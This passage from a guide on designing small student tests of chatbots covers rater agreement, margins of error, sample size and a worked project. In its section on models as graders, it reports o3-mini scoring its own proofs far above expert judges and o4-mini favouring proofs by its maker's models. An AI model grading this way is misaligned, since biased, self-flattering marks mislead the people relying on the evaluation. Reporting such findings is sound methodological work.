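Some researchers therefore add a second statistic, Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each mark is. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846 for the same answers to a question that rarely got a "yes". The two sets of 40 have AC1 values of 0.68 and 0.88, and the set with the higher kappa has the lower AC1. Both statistics are valid, but disagreements about a rare mark lower kappa sharply, while agreements about a common mark keep AC1 high. Instead of choosing one, a student team can publish the four counts so that readers can calculate either.

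Researchers often describe kappa values in words. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) uses Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These boundaries are conventions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* describes 0.411 as "fair", although it falls just inside the "moderate" band. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) instead sets a minimum of 0.60 for strong agreement, but notes that many texts ask for 0.80.

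Similar kappas can also come with very different rates of agreement. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two language models to code chatbots' answers about disputed inventions, such as who invented the radio. The two models agreed 97.0% of the time on whether an answer left out every rival inventor, with a kappa of 0.60. On a scale with three levels they agreed 79.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. The kappa of 0.60 counts as "moderate" and the 0.61 as "substantial", even though the models agreed far more often on the first task. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was high on that task because few answers left out every rival.

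### How well do trained people agree?

Agreement depends heavily on what scorers have to judge. Khan and colleagues tested AI agents that explain how small neural networks work. Two computer science graduate students, with the same training and instructions throughout, judged whether each agent had identified the network's overall task, whether it had described each component's role correctly, and whether its proposed experiment would test its hypothesis. The table gives the students' kappas for two rounds of marking, and its last column gives the agreement between people and language models in the first round.

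| What they judged | Two people, first round | Two people, second round | People and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall task | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Role of a component | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Whether the experiment tests the hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

For the first two judgements, the scorer compares a description with a correct one. The third has no reference answer, so the scorer has to imagine what the experiment would show. The low kappas therefore suggest a vague question more than careless scorers. Khan and colleagues left the experiment mark out of their official measures for this reason. Keeping the lower mark only makes the result stricter, although they write that it rules out the subjectivity.

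Explanation marks for chatbots probably fall between these extremes. Four people independently classified 192 rules for Beger and colleagues, with an average kappa of 0.70. They agreed on 85% of the rules, compared with about half expected by chance. Their disagreements suggest that some of the published classes may be wrong. But random errors would tend to shrink the difference between o3's rules and people's, so they are unlikely to have created it. It would be a more serious problem if the scorers could tell which rules came from a model and expected those rules to be worse.

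In the riddle study, the coders agreed slightly less on whether a person had reasoned literally or looked for a trick (kappa 0.77 to 0.78) than on whether the answer was right. This fits the common experience that reasoning is harder to mark than answers.

Finer scales make agreement harder. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) had two people judge whether changing a model's internal activity had restored a correct answer. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.68 for a yes-or-no mark and 0.54 on a five-level scale. A small team is therefore better off using yes-or-no marks with a few named exceptions, like those in the explanation rubric, than marks out of ten.

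A low kappa can also help a team find a question that needs repair. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked the same 15 essays from Thailand's bar exam. Their average kappa was 0.47, using a version that counts near misses as partial agreement. Much of the disagreement came from three answers to one question. Without those answers, the examiners' reliability was 0.73 on a related measure, close to the 0.79 for three language models that marked the same answers.

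### Does double scoring change the conclusions?

The bar exam study shows that a mark depends partly on which examiner gives it, but it doesn't measure how much a second mark helps. The Spearman-Brown formula can estimate this. The average correlation between two examiners' rankings was 0.52, so the average of two marks would have a reliability of about 0.68. That is a useful gain, but nearly a third of the variation in the averaged marks would still come from the examiners.

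Systematic reviews provide more direct evidence. People who extract data alone make many errors. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimated error rate of about 30%, counting even small discrepancies, and *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites a study that found errors in 20 of 34 reviews. Experience doesn't reliably prevent these errors. Extracting the data twice reduces them, but only slightly according to the case study. In the studies it cites, the errors had no statistically significant effect on the main results.

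A second extractor corrects some errors but seldom changes the conclusion of a medical review. One likely reason is that a review combines many studies, so small errors in different directions partly cancel. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* therefore suggests that researchers can limit double extraction to the data that the conclusions depend on.

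Scoring errors matter more in student tests because the tests are small and the chatbots' scores are often close. At George Mason, a second scorer could easily have reversed GPT-5's two-answer lead over Claude. A team short of time can follow the medical advice by having two people mark all the explanations but only a sample of the one-word answers, which need little judgment. Marking a sample twice, as Dekoninck and colleagues did, lets a team estimate the error rate but corrects only the errors in that sample.

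### Can a language model be the second scorer?

A model can mark hundreds of responses in minutes. Petrov and colleagues tested three models as markers, giving each the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good marking. Two of them, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, gave scores that were far too high. The judges gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. It gave its highest score to QwQ, a model to which the judges had given 1.2 points.

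The third, o4-mini, gave marks closer to the judges', but compared with those marks it gave 41.3% more points to proofs by models from its maker, OpenAI, than to the rest. A team should therefore never use a chatbot to mark its own answers, and should be wary of using one to mark answers from another chatbot made by the same company.

Those graders date from early 2025. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested newer ones. They planted errors in 48 correct solutions to the same Olympiad problems and had two experts grade each one from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.76. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a seven-point difference counts 49 times as much as a one-point difference.

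The models stayed below 0.70 even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without those, the best reached 0.53. Taking the most common of 16 grades from the same model improved its agreement with the experts by only about 5% on average. The runs used a setting that makes a model's replies nearly the same each time, so the 16 grades were far from independent. Even with more varied replies, a model would tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the Spearman-Brown formula would overestimate the benefit of combining its grades.

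Models grade better when the task is simpler. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 90.8% of proofs when it only had to judge whether they were correct, about as often as two judges matched each other. If 5% of the human verdicts are wrong, even a flawless grader would match only 95% of them. Short puzzle answers are easier still to grade. Fascendini and colleagues used a language model to code all 5,400 model responses to their riddles, and a person independently coded 240 of them. The kappas between the model and the person were 0.90 to 0.93 for whether the answer was right and 0.81 to 0.83 for the type of reasoning.

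These figures are higher than those for the two human coders in the same study, but they don't show that the model is a better scorer. The human coders classified people's handwritten answers, which may have been harder to read and classify than a chatbot's tidy sentence.

A check on a random sample can miss a serious fault if the errors fall mostly on one kind of response. Li and colleagues found such a fault when GPT-5.4 marked 480 responses to their matched pairs, for which they already knew the right marks. When they told it the hidden requirement behind each pair, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle, it rejected 95 of the 96 correct answers to questions from which they had removed the requirement. It marked everything else correctly, so its overall accuracy was still 80%. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it marked all 480 correctly.

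The extra information had made the grader repeat the mistake the test was meant to detect. Anyone who used its marks would have concluded that the chatbots hardly ever noticed a missing requirement. A team that uses a model to mark matched pairs should therefore have it mark each version separately, and check its marks on both.

Using a model as a scorer also can't make up for a vague rubric. In the study by Khan and colleagues, models and people agreed well on the judgements where people agreed with each other, but poorly on the experiments. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* gave three models identical instructions for coding medical advice, and their average kappa with one another was 0.118. High agreement between models doesn't prove that they are accurate, since they may have learned the same habits from similar text.

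A model is more useful as a critic than as one of the two scorers. After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing their judges a list of possible errors that o4-mini had found, without a verdict. The judges said this helped them work faster and spot more mistakes, and they didn't become more likely to agree with o4-mini's own verdicts. But two scorers who read the same list are no longer fully independent, because both may accept the same false alarm or miss the same error.

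A student team can avoid this by having the model score only after both people have recorded their marks. The team should use a chatbot that isn't in the test and give it the question, the key and the rubric. The most useful responses to recheck are those where the two people agreed but the model disagreed with them, because the adjudicator wouldn't otherwise see them.

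## How large should a student test be, and how should it be run?

A team of four can test two chatbots on 12 matched pairs of questions, asking each chatbot every question five times, in about 44 hours of combined work. A test of that size can reveal a large difference between the chatbots but will usually miss a small one. A team with time to spare should add questions before adding runs, because repeating a question doesn't show how the chatbot would handle a different one.

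### Two sources of chance

A chatbot's score depends partly on which questions the team happened to write. Another team with the same aim would have written different ones, and the chatbot might have found them easier. The score also depends on how the chatbot happened to answer on each run, since it picks its words partly at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If a team asks *n* questions *K* times each, the variance of the average score (the square of its typical error) is

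$$\frac{V_q + V_r/K}{n}$$

Here $V_q$ measures how much the chatbot's success rate varies from question to question, and $V_r$ measures how much its answers to the same question vary from run to run. More questions reduce both parts, but more runs reduce only the second.

In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so $V_q$ is 1/12 and $V_r$ is 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions also halves the variance, and each further doubling halves it again.

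Repetition often helps less than this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each. On average, a model succeeded every time or failed every time on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would therefore have narrowed the margin of error by 14% for a typical model and by 23% at most. Their settings made the replies less random than usual, so repetition may help a little more in a chat window. But on the car wash question, 38 of Opper's 53 models were also right on all ten runs or on none.

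*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Repeated runs are enough to estimate accuracy on the test's own questions. Most teams want to make claims about the wider set, and for that they need more questions.

A common mistake is to treat 24 questions with five runs each as 120 separate questions. If a chatbot always gives the same answer to a question, runs two to five are copies of run one. Zhou and colleagues found that counting their runs this way made the margin of error for new problems about half as wide as it should have been.

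### How wide is the margin of error?

The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the long-run rate it estimates. For a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 8.5 out of 10, or 85%, has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/10}$, or 11 percentage points. The same percentage on 80 questions has a standard error of 4 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about 22 points for ten questions and 8 points for 80. The leading chatbots tested at George Mason scored between 82% and 86% on 80 questions, so the differences between them were well within the 8-point margin.

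On ten questions, the formula gives a range of 63% to 107%, which is impossible. It also gives a perfect score no margin at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, its 95% ranges contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods, and so do the newer guidelines for small tests in Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. With *z* = 1.96, the interval is

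$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on 80 questions | 77% to 93% | 76% to 91% |
| 85% on 10 questions | 63% to 107% | 54% to 96% |
| 10 out of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 7 out of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% |

The same calculation works for ten runs of one question, but the result applies only to that question. GPT-5 got the car wash question right on seven of ten runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%.

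Ten successes in ten runs are also weaker evidence than they look. A chatbot that fails 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all ten ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). Five models passed all ten of Opper's runs, but any one of them could still fail one run in five.

### How big a difference can a small test detect?

When two chatbots answer the same questions, the team should compare their scores question by question. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, and comparing them this way removes much of that effect. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference such a test would detect 80% of the time. The table applies it to the example above and adds Miller's assumption that the two chatbots tend to miss the same questions (a correlation of 0.5). The figures are in percentage points, and those for 12 questions are rough.

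| Questions | One run each | Five runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54 | 34 | 27 |
| 24 | 38 | 24 | 19 |
| 60 | 24 | 15 | 12 |
| 80 | 21 | 13 | 10 |

Asking 60 questions once takes as many replies as asking 12 questions five times, but it can detect a difference as small as 24 points, compared with 34. It also does slightly better than asking 12 questions an unlimited number of times. A test at George Mason asked 80 questions once each and found a 13-point gap between the best and worst chatbots. The table suggests that a test of that size would often miss such a gap.

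Professional tests have the same problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a set of mathematics tests called MathArena, warns that its proof-writing contests have too few problems, only 6 to 12 each, to compare models reliably. Miller estimates that a test needs nearly 1,000 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, even without any variation between runs.

### A complete project for four people

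Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev want to know which of two chatbots, X and Y, more often adjusts its answer when a relevant fact about time changes. They write 12 matched pairs of questions. The first question in pair 1 reads, "Priya's watch is ten minutes fast and shows 2:45. Her train leaves at 3:10, and the station is a 20-minute walk away. If she sets off now, will she catch it?" She will, because it is really 2:35. In the second version, the watch is ten minutes slow, so it is really 2:55 and she will miss the train. A chatbot that ignores the fault in the watch will answer "yes" both times. The team writes every pair so that a shortcut like this gives the right answer only to the first version.

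The other 11 pairs need different situations, such as opening hours, cooking times and time zones, because twelve puzzles about faulty watches would be little better than one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports that a model's score on 100 school maths problems typically varied by 2.7 points from sample to sample when every problem had its own template. It varied by 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates.

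Each chatbot gets each of the 24 questions five times, in a new conversation every time, which makes 240 responses. Two people mark each response for its answer and its explanation. The work is divided so that nobody marks a question they wrote or a reply they collected:

| Pairs | Writes questions and key | Collects replies | Mark separately | Settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Ana | Chloe | Ben and Dev | Ana |
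| 7–12 | Ben | Dev | Ana and Chloe | Ben |

Chloe and Dev see no answer keys until they have collected all the replies. Ana and Ben may be inclined to defend their own keys when they settle disagreements, so a team with a fifth member could give that job to someone else.

The following times are estimates, and a trial with one pair will show whether they are realistic.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
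| Write 12 pairs with keys (45 minutes each) | 9 |
| Try them on classmates and repair them | 3 |
| Practise marking (four people, 45 minutes each) | 3 |
| Collect 240 replies (2 minutes each) | 8 |
| Remove names and shuffle | 1 |
| Mark every reply twice (480 readings, 90 seconds each) | 12 |
| Settle disagreements | 2 |
| Analyse and write up | 6 |
| **Total** | **44** |

That is 11 hours each. Message limits may spread the collection over several days. At GPT-5's original free limit of ten messages every five hours, Chloe and Dev would each need six sittings to collect their 60 replies from one chatbot.

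### What to fix in advance and what to record

Before the first run, the team should write down these decisions, date the page and give a copy to the teacher:

- the claim, the 24 questions and the answer key
- the chatbots, subscription plans and settings
- the number of runs and the order of the questions
- the exact wording of every message, including the request for an explanation
- what to do about refusals and crashes (for example, count a refusal as wrong and repeat a run that crashed)
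- the main comparison and how to calculate it

The last decision matters because repeated runs can usually be combined in more than one reasonable way. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) compared two equally defensible rules for combining repeated tests of eight models. Switching rules changed the results for four of the models and moved the headline figure by 7 points. A team that chooses its rule after seeing the scores can easily pick the one that supports its hunch, even without meaning to.

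The record sheet has one row per response. Here is an invented row, turned on its side to fit:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Response code | 137 |
| Question and run | Pair 1, second version, run 3 |
| Chatbot, model name and plan | Y, name as shown on screen, free |
| Settings | Reasoning on, search off, memory off |
| Date and time | 9 March, 16:20 |
| Full reply | "The real time is 2:55, so she arrives at 3:15. No." |
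| Ben's marks (answer, explanation) | 1, 1 |
| Dev's marks (answer, explanation) | 1, 0 |
| Final marks (answer, explanation) | 1, 1 |
| Reason for the final mark | The reply corrects the watch and adds the walk |

Each scorer gets a copy with only the code, the question and the reply. The team should keep every reply and publish the test date with the results. Within ten weeks of Sarkar's measurements, four of the eight models were no longer available, so nobody could repeat the study exactly.

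### Analysing the results by pair

The next table shows invented results. Each chatbot could get up to five answers right on each version, for a maximum of ten per pair. A chatbot that always gives the same answer scores five, and one that guesses scores five on average.

| Pair | X: first + second version | Y: first + second version | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 2 = 7 | X |
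| 2 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 3 = 8 | X |
| 3 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | X |
| 4 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Y |
| 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 0 = 5 | X |
| 6 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 4 = 9 | X |
| 7 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 2 = 6 | X |
| 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Y |
| 9 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 3 = 8 | X |
| 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 4 = 9 | X |
| 11 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 1 = 6 | X |
| 12 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 4 = 9 | X |
| **Total** | **57 + 52 = 109** | **58 + 36 = 94** | **X on 10, Y on 2** |

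On the first versions alone, Y would have finished one answer ahead. The difference between the chatbots appears only on the second versions.

The sign test asks how surprising a 10–2 split would be if each chatbot were equally likely to do better on any pair. There are $2^{12}$ = 4,096 possible sequences of winners. X wins ten pairs in 66 of them, 11 pairs in 12 of them and all 12 in one, for a total of 79. Y could have come out ahead by the same margin, so a two-sided test doubles the count:

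$$p = 2 \times \frac{66 + 12 + 1}{4096} \approx 0.04$$

A split at least this uneven would therefore occur about 4% of the time by chance. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05. If X had won nine pairs and Y three, *p* would have been 0.15, so changing the outcome of one pair can change whether the result is significant. The *p*-value is not the probability that the chatbots are equally good.

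The sign test does not measure how much better the winner did on each pair, so the team should also report the size of the difference. X averaged 12.5 points more than Y (91% against 78%). Miller's paired method gives a rough 95% range of 3 to 22 points for this difference, using a larger multiplier of 2.2 because there are only 12 pairs.

If the chatbots tie on a pair, the usual rule is to leave it out. With eight wins for X, two for Y and two ties, the test uses ten pairs and *p* is 0.11. Ties are likely if the questions are easy for both chatbots, and they quickly weaken the test. With only five untied pairs, even a 5–0 result gives *p* = 0.06. The team should report the number of ties, because many ties may mean the chatbots are about equally good at these questions.

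Twelve pairs are close to the minimum for this kind of test. Arawjo's free analysis software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The sign test is still valid with 12, but it often misses real differences. If X would do better than Y on 80% of all such pairs, a test with 12 pairs would give a significant result only 56% of the time, compared with 81% for 24 pairs. Running 24 pairs twice each would take just 192 replies, although the team would have to write 12 more pairs and might get more ties. Five runs mainly help the team tell a steady failure, such as Y's on the second version of pair 5, from an occasional one.

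A second table, again with invented figures, gives the four counts for answers and explanations:

| Chatbot | Right, valid | Right, invalid | Wrong, valid | Wrong, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 101 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Y | 83 | 11 | 4 | 22 |

### The risk of many comparisons

The team might also want to test the explanations, the first versions alone, and only the questions about trains. Each extra test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. With six independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 26% ($1 - 0.95^6$).

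Comparing four chatbots with one another takes six tests. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/6, or about 0.008. One chatbot would then have to beat another on 11 of 12 pairs. Arawjo considers this correction stricter than necessary when the comparisons share questions, and recommends other methods that the software applies automatically. A small team can avoid most of the problem by comparing only two chatbots, naming one main test in advance, and describing anything else it notices as a hunch for the next test.

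The invented results would support this conclusion: "On 12 pairs of everyday timing questions, tested on 8 and 9 March with reasoning on and search off, X adjusted its answers to the changed fact more reliably than Y. It did better on 10 of the 12 pairs (*p* = 0.04)."

These results would not support the claim that "X can reason about time and Y can't", because Y got 36 of 60 answers right on the second versions, and it got all ten right on pair 4. They also would not show that X is right 91% of the time in ordinary use, because the team chose questions with a tempting wrong answer.

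### How do other classroom exercises compare?

Other teachers have designed shorter exercises. Crow's *How well does ChatGPT think and reason statistically?* describes one in which introductory statistics students first choose methods for several case studies themselves. They then work in pairs to test ChatGPT on the same questions, and hand in their transcripts and reflections. The teacher can compare how students do with and without the chatbot. But students ask ChatGPT follow-up questions, so their hints may have contributed to a good final answer.

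*How Logical Is Chat-GPT?*, a set of slides from a logic course for liberal arts students, describes an exercise that takes one lesson and a follow-up discussion. The teacher puts eight questions to ChatGPT, and teams of two or three judge each answer and look for errors in its justification. ChatGPT earned 8.5 of 16 marks. It answered six of the eight questions correctly but earned full marks on only two, because many of its justifications were faulty. In one case it correctly called an argument valid, but its justification treated the two halves of an "if" statement as separate premises. The teacher also grades the teams' judgements, so the exercise directly tests whether students can spot a bad argument, which is its main purpose. Eight questions are too few to measure ChatGPT's logic (the Wilson interval for six out of eight is 41% to 93%).

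*Reasoning and Large-Language Models*, a final-year project at University College Cork in Ireland, is closer to professional research. The student adapted 80 questions from aptitude tests, changing the numbers, wording and patterns to make memorised answers less useful. Three models from the company Mistral answered them, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Every model got more answers right with the prompt, but the written steps were often repetitive and didn't always connect. A single automatic method scored all the reasoning, so the marking was more consistent than at George Mason, but running such a project takes programming skills.

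### Do these exercises improve students' judgement?

There is some evidence that teaching can help, but very little about this kind of test. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a study of 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, which included practice in checking replies. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers had left important information out of half the suggested prompts.

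Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of these faulty prompts, while the other pupils accepted 67%. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their judgements of whether a reply was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been adequate, as they should. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. Which classes attended the workshop depended on timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond two days.

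Other studies provide weaker evidence. In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), average ratings for checking AI output and for detecting made-up facts rose by 1.0 and 1.2 points during the course. But ratings may not reflect what students do, since Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' descriptions of their attitudes and habits didn't predict how well they handled the chatbot. Hosseini (2026), in *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes*, built a database course around errors in AI output, and students' average score on a seven-question test rose from 4.3 to 6.8. But the study had only 13 students and no comparison group, and the test measured knowledge of databases. The improvement Shehu reported at George Mason was also measured without a comparison group.

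Finding errors is hard even for students who know the subject. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power engineering students looked for three mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT. Eleven found all three, and seven found none. One student had first solved the problem independently and got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT.

That student needed a reliable answer to check against, which a test with an answer key provides. Two experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggest why this might matter. When people learned the right answers as they went along, they adjusted their trust to how reliable the assistant was. When they didn't learn the answers, the main analysis found no such adjustment. Students who mark a chatbot against a key get this kind of feedback, so the exercise could plausibly improve their judgement, but none of these studies tested that.

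A teacher with two similar classes could check whether running a chatbot test makes students better at judging chatbot replies. Both classes would first judge 20 replies, half of them wrong. One class would then run its test while the other waited. A few weeks later, both would judge 20 new replies, and then the second class would run its test.
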